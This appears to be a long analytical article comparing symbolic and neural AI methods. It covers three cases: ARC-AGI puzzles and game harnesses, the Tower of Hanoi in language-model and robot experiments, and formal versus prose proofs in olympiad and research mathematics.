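The figures for late 2025 come from an ARC Prize post that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. Poetiq, a small company, built a system in which a model improves its solution over several rounds. The system scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.5 alone, at almost 14 times the cost. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results* show that models without such a system scored far higher less than a year later. Systems like Poetiq's were useful while models were weak at these puzzles, but better training raised scores more.

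Costs are harder to trace for 2026 because *Results* lists only scores. ARC Prize described Opus 5 as slightly more expensive than earlier leaders with similar scores. But cheaper models also became much better. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster, less expensive line, scored 89.2% in September. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by 2026 standards, scored 42.4%, more than Opus 4.5 had scored at $2.20 per task. OpenAI also priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% lower per token than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

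ARC Prize's annual competition limits spending on computation much more strictly, to $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to an older version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents per task, close to Berman's score that year and probably for a small fraction of the money.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed examples with simple games. A player tries actions on a grid and sees what changes, without being told the controls, the rules or the goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

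Those two results use different measures. ARC Prize scores models by how few actions they need on each level compared with a good human player:

$$\text{score}=\min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

If the person took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. At launch, that person was the second-best of ten first-time players, so many people would also score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The formula counts only actions in the game, so a model doesn't lose points for reasoning longer between moves.

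A model can do well on the static puzzles but poorly on the games. In November 2026, *Results* listed Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of such a gap may come from the software that connects a model to a game.

### What the harness remembers

That software, called a harness, turns each state of the game into text, sends it to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the game's history the model receives.

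OpenAI investigated the harness after OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not why it had made those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

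OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning, and it replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises them. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in such a result, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra itself in September. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of reasoning effort. The costs below are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

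| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The model scored higher and cost less with the adapter at every setting. Adapter runs also cost less with more reasoning, possibly because a model that reasons longer about each move needs fewer moves. ARC Prize ran these tests on unpublished games, of which there are at most 110, so the 99.9% run cost at least $170 per game. Human testers received about $12.78 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

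The adapter contains no logical rules, solver or knowledge of the games, so its effect is evidence about memory, not about whether symbolic scaffolding helps. Astra could play the games when it had more memory, which shows that most of its failures in the Standard harness were not failures to understand them.

Astra invented a symbolic shorthand for its notes in the games. One example, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. The notation looks like code, but no program interprets it, so its meaning is only partly formal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 5, which translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

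Astra did much better when it kept more than these notes, so they were evidently an incomplete record of what it had worked out. ARC Prize switched on retained reasoning and compaction together, so either may account for the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the run with reasoning effort set to "none" still beat the best Standard run by 34 points. That run presumably had little private reasoning to retain, which suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation.

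The adapter also makes the system harder to inspect, because ARC Prize can read Astra's notes but not the reasoning state that the adapter preserves.

Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the company didn't develop them for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses made for the test. By November, *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page doesn't state which harness produced each score, but its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the newer scores probably also depend on the companies' own context management.

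### Game rules as Python

Rodionov (2026) gave a model more explicitly symbolic help in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, building an agent that writes the rules of each game as a Python program. For example, if pressing "right" moves a blue square one cell, the agent writes a function that predicts the next grid. A verifier then replays all the moves so far and compares the function's predictions with what happened. If the square once stopped at a grey cell, the prediction for that move is wrong, and the agent has to add a rule about walls.

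A program that listed every grid seen so far would also pass the verifier, but it could not predict new ones. The agent therefore simplifies its program, which favours general rules over memorised cases. It then uses the program to plan its moves before acting in the game. With four possible moves, there are about a million sequences of ten, and a computer can try them all in the simulation without using any actions that count towards the score.

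With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and scored 41.29%. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% in the official harness, though on different games. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with better memory but no code, so an older model with executable rules did better than its successor without them. This is good evidence that executable rules help, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the agent's program also serves as memory by keeping everything it has learned about the game in a file. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes another agent that models these games as programs.

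Rodionov gave his agent no game-specific code or prompts. This matters because help written by hand for one game transfers badly to others. When ARC Prize and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness hand-built for a known game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An agent that writes its own rules can write new ones for each game, but this takes more computation.

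Strong models may now do this without being told to. In PRO-LONG, another research group's harness that lets a model run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, then added separate programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with the game. But Astra got its near-perfect scores with the adapter, where it could not run code. By September 2026, a strong model with a good memory could solve these games without executable rules.

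The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Companies also knew the format before they trained the newest models. Witness, Guanghan Ning's private test of puzzle games, suggests that this familiarity affects scores. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

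## The Tower of Hanoi: language models, robots and planners

Programming courses teach beginners the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi. The hard part is carrying it out without a mistake, whereas in an ARC task it is finding the rule.

The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first, the largest at the bottom. A player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg.

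To move three disks, you move the upper two to the middle peg, then the largest to the third peg, then the two on top of it. Moving two disks is the same problem one size smaller, so a program can call itself:

```
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n == 0: return
    hanoi(n-1, start, spare, goal)
    print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
    hanoi(n-1, spare, goal, start)
```

Each size takes twice as many moves as the one below it, plus one for the largest disk:

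$$T(n)=2\,T(n-1)+1=2^n-1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million. The program has five lines in every case, so the length of a rule is a poor predictor of how many steps it takes to carry out. Each move is also easy to work out. In the shortest solution, every other move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

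### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used the puzzle to test models trained to reason at length before answering. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to write out every move and could not run code. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens. Each model gave 25 answers for each number of disks. A simulator replayed the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a legal solution didn't have to be the shortest.

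With five disks, Claude's reasoning version was almost always right. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero with a few more. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Across the four kinds of puzzle in the study, reasoning helped only on medium-sized puzzles. On small ones, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens, and on large ones both kinds of model failed. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to reason less as the puzzles grew, although most were far below their token limit.

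Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models had trouble following a procedure, not just finding one. Critics replied that the models already knew this algorithm, so the prompt added no new information. Shojaee and colleagues therefore point to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces swap sides, where supplying an algorithm didn't help either. But that algorithm is a trial-and-error search that tries every piece and backtracks from dead ends, which is far more work to follow than a fixed sequence of steps. The Hanoi result is better evidence, and it suggests that the models knew the algorithm but couldn't execute it reliably.

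### Too long to write out?

A published comment by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributes the models' failures to the limit on output length. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution (40,950 tokens) but not a 13-disk one (81,910). But the models' accuracy collapsed at eight or nine disks, where a solution takes only 2,550 or 5,110 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

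That can explain unfinished lists, but hardly wrong moves near the start. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so moves with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 with eight.

A more direct test is to ask for a few moves at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each prompt from the position the model had reached. It still struggled from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to fail at four disks, often moving disks back and forth in legal moves that made no progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that showing Claude and DeepSeek models the position after each move did not delay the collapse.

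Even when a player can see the position, choosing the next move from the middle of a game requires finding the largest disk that is out of place, working out where the smaller ones must go to free it, and repeating this for smaller disks until reaching one that can move.

### Small errors multiply

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is then

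$$P=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With 99% accuracy per move, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The collapse looks sudden even though the model's skill at a single move never changes. This undermines the argument by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, that genuine reasoning should decline gradually as a puzzle grows and that an abrupt decline is a sign of pattern matching. The paper itself gives the same formula, which implies that even a machine that followed the algorithm faithfully, except for random slips on one step in a hundred, would collapse abruptly.

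*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea by asking for only the first moves of a ten-disk game, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, matching a model in which small random errors accumulate.

A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results, though. At 1% per move, more than a quarter of five-disk solutions should have failed, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it had made more than 100 correct moves with ten. The error rate apparently rises with puzzle size, perhaps because the models reason less on larger puzzles and so check less. Randomness in how models normally choose tokens doesn't explain all the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, its accuracy collapsed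 at eight disks instead of nine.

### Impossible crossings

Apple's study also had a clear mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat has three seats, but Shojaee and colleagues included larger groups and counted the models' failures on them. They dropped those cases after Lawsen pointed this out, but replied that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

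Not all reasoning models failed this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-seat boat that Apple used for three pairs. With four seats, it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, which takes almost 200 crossings. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats the same two crossings. The hardest cases for Gemini were four and five pairs with three seats, where few sequences of crossings work.

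Long executions therefore aren't always hard for a network. Hanoi is harder than ferrying because the next move depends on where all the disks are. Difficulty also depends on the goal. Lawsen notes that Apple's prompt for a block-stacking puzzle required the *shortest* solution, which is NP-hard to find, although the simulator accepted any correct one.

### Writing the program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 328,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to measure accuracy precisely, but the difference in length doesn't depend on the number of trials.

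Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter or a scratchpad to save their progress in. With suitable tools, the reasoning models outperformed their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty, and they did not always use more tokens. Some puzzles were still too hard for both kinds of model.

Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools because, they argue, standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that produces one hasn't shown that it understands the problem. That is reasonable for a study of what a network can do unaided. But someone who needs the puzzle solved can have the network write the five-line program and an interpreter run it to generate the million moves. Lawsen's test doesn't show whether the network could write the program if the puzzle were new.

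### What newer models do

Utsho and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, one of them Hanoi. Accuracy again fell sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that differed between puzzles. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

All of these models date from 2025, and there seem to be no published Hanoi results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6. Eight disks is probably no longer the limit, since GPT-6 with a good memory solves nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, which take long sequences of dependent moves. The formula still applies to any model that makes errors, so halving the error rate per move adds roughly one disk to the largest puzzle the model can solve.

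### A robot with three or four blocks

A robot solving the Tower of Hanoi has to see and grip the pieces as well as choose the moves. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of controlling a simulated robot arm. Their version of the puzzle uses coloured blocks of different sizes instead of disks, and three areas on a table instead of pegs.

One controller was π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such a model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements of the arm. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 demonstrations. Half were complete three-block games, using three of four available blocks, and half began from random legal positions. They made two versions:

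- The end-to-end version received a single command, "Play Towers of Hanoi", and had to work out the moves.
- The planner-guided version received a correct plan as one command at a time, such as "Pick the red block". A detector in the simulator triggered the next command when it had finished.

The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up a block and placing it, none of which showed a complete game. Its symbolic part describes actions by their conditions and effects. Roughly, placing block *x* on block *y* requires that the arm holds *x*, that nothing is on *y* and that *x* is smaller than *y*, and the effect is that *x* is on *y*. A solver inferred these descriptions from a graph of which situations can follow which. But people had labelled the transitions in that graph, and π0 didn't receive those labels. At test time, a user also specified the start and the goal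 in symbols.

A standard planner then searched for a sequence of actions, and small neural networks carried out each one. Both controllers saw the same two camera views and the position of the arm. The neurosymbolic system used a separate network to locate the blocks, so it had to perceive them too. Duggan and colleagues averaged the following results over 50 attempts at each task:

| | End-to-end π0 | Planner-guided π0 | Neurosymbolic |
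|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single move completed | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three blocks solved | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks solved | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Power in use | 115.2 W | 114.0 W | 19.4 W |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |
| Energy per four-block attempt | 5.77 kJ | 4.96 kJ | 1.44 kJ |

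Training the end-to-end model, π0, took about 80 times as much energy as training the neurosymbolic system, 19 kilowatt-hours against 0.24. On three blocks, each π0 attempt used almost ten times as much energy. Counting failed attempts, π0 used about 23 kJ per solved game and the neurosymbolic system 0.9 kJ, a ratio of 27. The four-block figures understate π0's energy use because the simulator stopped an attempt after 750 steps without progress.

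### Was it the planner?

Most of the gap between π0's 34% and the neurosymbolic system's 95% can be explained by how reliably each completes a single move, without assuming that π0 couldn't plan. Three blocks take seven moves. A system that completes each move 87% of the time, with independent errors, would finish seven in a row 38% of the time, close to π0's 34%. At 99% per move, it would finish 93% of the time, close to the neurosymbolic system's 95%. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute π0's failures mainly to poor movements, such as repeatedly missing a grasp, rather than to the wrong order of moves.

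Four blocks take 15 moves, so by the same arithmetic π0 should solve about 12%. It solved none and completed 2.5% of the task on average. With four blocks, the first one has to go to the middle area, but π0 took it to the right, as it had learned to do with three. The neurosymbolic system's ability to make a new plan clearly mattered here.

A correct plan wasn't enough, however. The planner-guided version of π0 received the correct instruction but still carried the block to the right. It was also worse than the end-to-end version at single moves. Duggan and colleagues hadn't expected it to do so badly on three blocks. They suspect that the variety of examples for each command made its movements less precise, while the end-to-end version partly memorised the three-block game. The neurosymbolic system worked because its motor networks carried out the planner's instructions.

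Duggan and colleagues also had GPT-5 plan from a picture of the start and one of the goal. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and 16% invalid, and each took about a minute. Two small models that ran on the researchers' own computer, Qwen with 7 billion parameters and PaliGemma with 3 billion, produced no valid plan. The researchers conclude that such models are neither reliable nor energy-efficient planners. For GPT-5, the claim about energy isn't based on a measurement, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's consumption. The invalid plans might also come from misreading the pictures, and a test that gives the positions in text could check this.

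### How far the energy figures generalise

The experiment measures energy directly, which few robotics studies do. But the task suits a symbolic planner unusually well. The cameras capture all the relevant information, the rules never change, and the robot only needs to pick up and place blocks. Four blocks on three areas have only 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 legal arrangements, compared with about 3.5 billion for twenty blocks, so searching them takes almost no computation.

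The four-block game is atypical only in size, since its rules and actions are unchanged and the training data included all four blocks. A sticking drawer or a folded towel would be atypical in content, and the planner couldn't represent either without new demonstrations and labels. π0 might also fail on them, but nobody tested that, and models of its kind are built to handle varied objects and instructions.

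The comparison also confounds the use of symbols with model size. π0 contains a language-and-vision network with about 2 billion parameters and needs a graphics processor, whereas the neurosymbolic system ran without one. A small network trained end to end on the same task might also use little energy. Without that comparison, the figures don't show how much of the saving came from the planner and how much from the smaller networks. They also leave out the energy used in π0's original training, which many tasks share, and the human work of labelling.

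The results therefore support conclusions only about jobs with stable rules that a few symbols can express, such as a fixed assembly sequence. For these jobs, a planner with small motor networks can be more reliable than a large general model and use far less energy.

### The argument for small specialists

Five Princeton researchers make a much broader proposal in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026). They want to replace single giant models with groups of small ones, each built around explicit abstractions of one field, such as a medical knowledge graph or a formal language for proofs. A small front-end model would split up a question about, say, a new drug and send the parts to specialist models for law and biochemistry.

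Belova and colleagues argue that today's language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, where exact abstractions already existed. They therefore propose that other fields first build such abstractions, then generate training problems from them to teach small specialist models. They predict that the proposed system would use orders of magnitude less energy per answer, because only the relevant specialists would run.

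The prediction depends on who builds the abstractions. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, and although language models could now draft much of the material, somebody would have to check it. There would also be no specialist for questions that fall between the chosen fields, and these questions are often the atypical ones.

In Apple's Hanoi experiment, models had an exact abstraction in the prompt and still couldn't carry it out over hundreds of steps. A small model trained on rules, as Belova and colleagues propose, may have the same weakness. Their proposal to pair models with solvers and proof checkers is more promising, because a program then executes or checks the rule.

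## Olympiad mathematics: formal proof against proof in plain language

Mathematicians write most proofs in a mixture of symbols and prose, so the meaning is only partly formalised. The symbols have exact definitions, but the prose skips steps with phrases such as "clearly" or "by symmetry", and readers have to judge whether they could fill the gaps. A formal proof has no gaps, so a program can check all of it.

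The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, allows a rough comparison of formal and plain-language proof. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind attempted the problems with formal systems in 2024 and in plain language in 2025.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. In Lean, "The sum of two even integers is even" becomes:

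```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)
```

The claim comes after the last colon. The brackets before it contain the assumptions that *a* and *b* are integers and both even. Lean's mathematical library defines an even number as one that equals *r* + *r* for some *r*, so a proof has to supply such an *r* for *a* + *b*. If *a* is *m* + *m* and *b* is *n* + *n*, then *m* + *n* works.

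Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier theorems. An author can write the word `sorry` in place of a missing step, but Lean then flags the proof as incomplete.

Lean can't check that a statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and Lean will accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative, which is false with ordinary subtraction. Such mistakes are common enough that the maintainers of Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems in Lean, ask contributors to report and fix them. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof but still has to read the statement and its definitions.

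### AlphaGeometry's extra points

AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems, uses its own formal language instead of Lean. Suppose a triangle *ABC* has a right angle at *C*, and *M* is the midpoint of *AB*. The task is to prove that *M* is as far from *C* as from *A*. A symbolic engine applies rules of geometry to the known facts until it finds nothing new. If its rules don't cover this case, it stops without a proof.

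A neural network then proposes an extra point, such as *N*, the midpoint of *AC*. The engine can now deduce that *MN* is parallel to *BC*, because a line through the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third. *MN* is therefore perpendicular to *AC*. The triangles *MNA* and *MNC* share the side *MN*, have equal sides *NA* and *NC*, and both have a right angle at *N*, so *MA* equals *MC*.

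*AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the engine needs this help because deduction alone can't introduce new objects. The two parts take turns until the engine reaches the conclusion. Each extra point slows deduction. Ten points form 45 pairs, and each pair defines a line, so there are 990 pairs of lines to compare. An eleventh point raises that number to 1,485.

The network may matter less than this description suggests. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry solved 24 of 30 past olympiad problems, while a system that added points at random, without a neural network, solved 25. The paper's own method, HAGeo, also had no neural network and reached gold-medal level by favouring points such as midpoints, reflections and intersections. The paper's engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's,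 which may explain part of the result. Still, on these problems, a fast engine with simple rules for choosing points could replace a network trained on hundreds of millions of examples.

AlphaGeometry was limited mainly by its formal language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the first version could express only 66% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 and solved 54% of the full set. DeepMind's researchers extended the language to cover moving points and equations between angles or distances, among other things. The second version could express 88% and solved 84%. In both versions, about three-quarters of the failures were problems that the language couldn't state. Better search could not have solved those without people first extending the language.

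### AlphaProof's search

DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. At each point, a language model suggests possible next steps, and Lean either rejects a step or returns what remains to be proved. With 20 plausible suggestions at each point, there are about 10 trillion possible ten-step proofs. AlphaProof therefore uses DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a neural network narrows the search, much as in AlphaGo (Lemmata, *AlphaProof and the IMO*).

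People had written too few Lean proofs to train such a system. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the researchers had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove them, and trained on every proof that passed Lean's check. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving.

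AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and learned from the ones it could prove, until it solved the original or stopped without a solution. This allowed it to adapt to unfamiliar problems but required a lot of extra computation.

In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Other problems took up to three days, far longer than the contest allows.

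People had translated the contest problems by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. The two unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. One concerns a snail that must cross a board with hidden monsters. It has a short solution in prose, but a formal version has to define what counts as a strategy for the snail.

### Gold medals in prose

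A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores of 35 with models that read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think | Unreleased language model |
| Form of proof | Formal | Prose | Prose |
| Translation of problems | By hand | None | None |
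| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Within the contest's limit | Within the contest's limit |
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Graders | Two prominent mathematicians | Olympiad graders | Three former medallists |

Google DeepMind (2025) published a statement in which the olympiad's president called most of Gemini's solutions easy to follow. OpenAI's model worked without internet access, code or other tools, according to The Decoder. The model did not answer the sixth problem. Two of its developers told Scientific American that this was a major step towards models that report that they have no solution instead of inventing a proof.

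These results are strong evidence that a machine doesn't need formal proof to solve olympiad problems, but they don't show that prose works better. The language models had improved for a year between the contests. The Decoder reports criticism of OpenAI for not disclosing its model's architecture, training data or costs. A time limit doesn't limit computation, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. To isolate the effect of formal language, one model would have to attempt the same problems with the same amount of computation, once in prose and once in Lean.

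Proof in plain language has one clear advantage, which is flexibility. A model that reads English doesn't need anyone to translate a problem about a snail and monsters into a formal language, and it can define whatever concepts the problem requires as it goes.

### When nobody has a marking scheme

Human grading works well at an olympiad because the proofs are short and the organisers already know a solution. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems from a challenge called First Proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether proofs of such problems are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts found a mistake in one proof the company had been confident about, and after expert feedback it considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct.

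Another model can do some of the grading. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a system that includes a model trained to judge prose proofs. The system exceeded the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 olympiad problems. But a trained judge can accept a proof with a persuasive mistake, whereas Lean rejects any invalid step unless Lean has a bug.

The olympiad soon became too easy to tell the best systems apart. In 2026, companies including the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores for their AI systems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

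### Finding first, certifying afterwards

By August 2026, OpenAI was applying its models to open problems and using Lean only at the end. That month it published ten results on long-standing problems. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how a model found the arguments, people and the model wrote them up, and the model translated them into Lean. The manuscript has 249 pages, but the Lean version contains no `sorry`, according to Quartz, so a reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can concentrate on the formal statements. OpenAI estimated that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation, excluding the formalisation.

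In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a proof that they can. OpenAI's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version in another 17, according to the announcement as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

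Formalising used to take far more labour. Two computer scientists estimated in 2005 that one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week to formalise. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for the 166-page proof. He concludes that AI has reduced the cost by a factor of about 10,000.

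That comparison is too generous. The factor of 20 is a guess, and without it the estimate falls to 6,640 hours. Cook also compares hours of human work with elapsed hours, during which a company can use any amount of computing power. The saving in labour is very large with or without the factor of 20, but we don't know how much money is saved.

The Lean proof also turned out not to match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but with a different argument from the written one. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has verified the theorem but not the 166-page written proof that people are trying to learn from.

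### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so about one in eleven had a reported full or partial solution. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

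About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch reports that the company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about possibly serious errors in those without a Lean proof.

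OpenAI adds Lean versions as it obtains them, so formalising some results is apparently still slow or difficult even with its best models. One likely reason is that Lean proofs can build only on formalised mathematics, and a new theorem may rely on hundreds of pages of earlier research not yet formalised.

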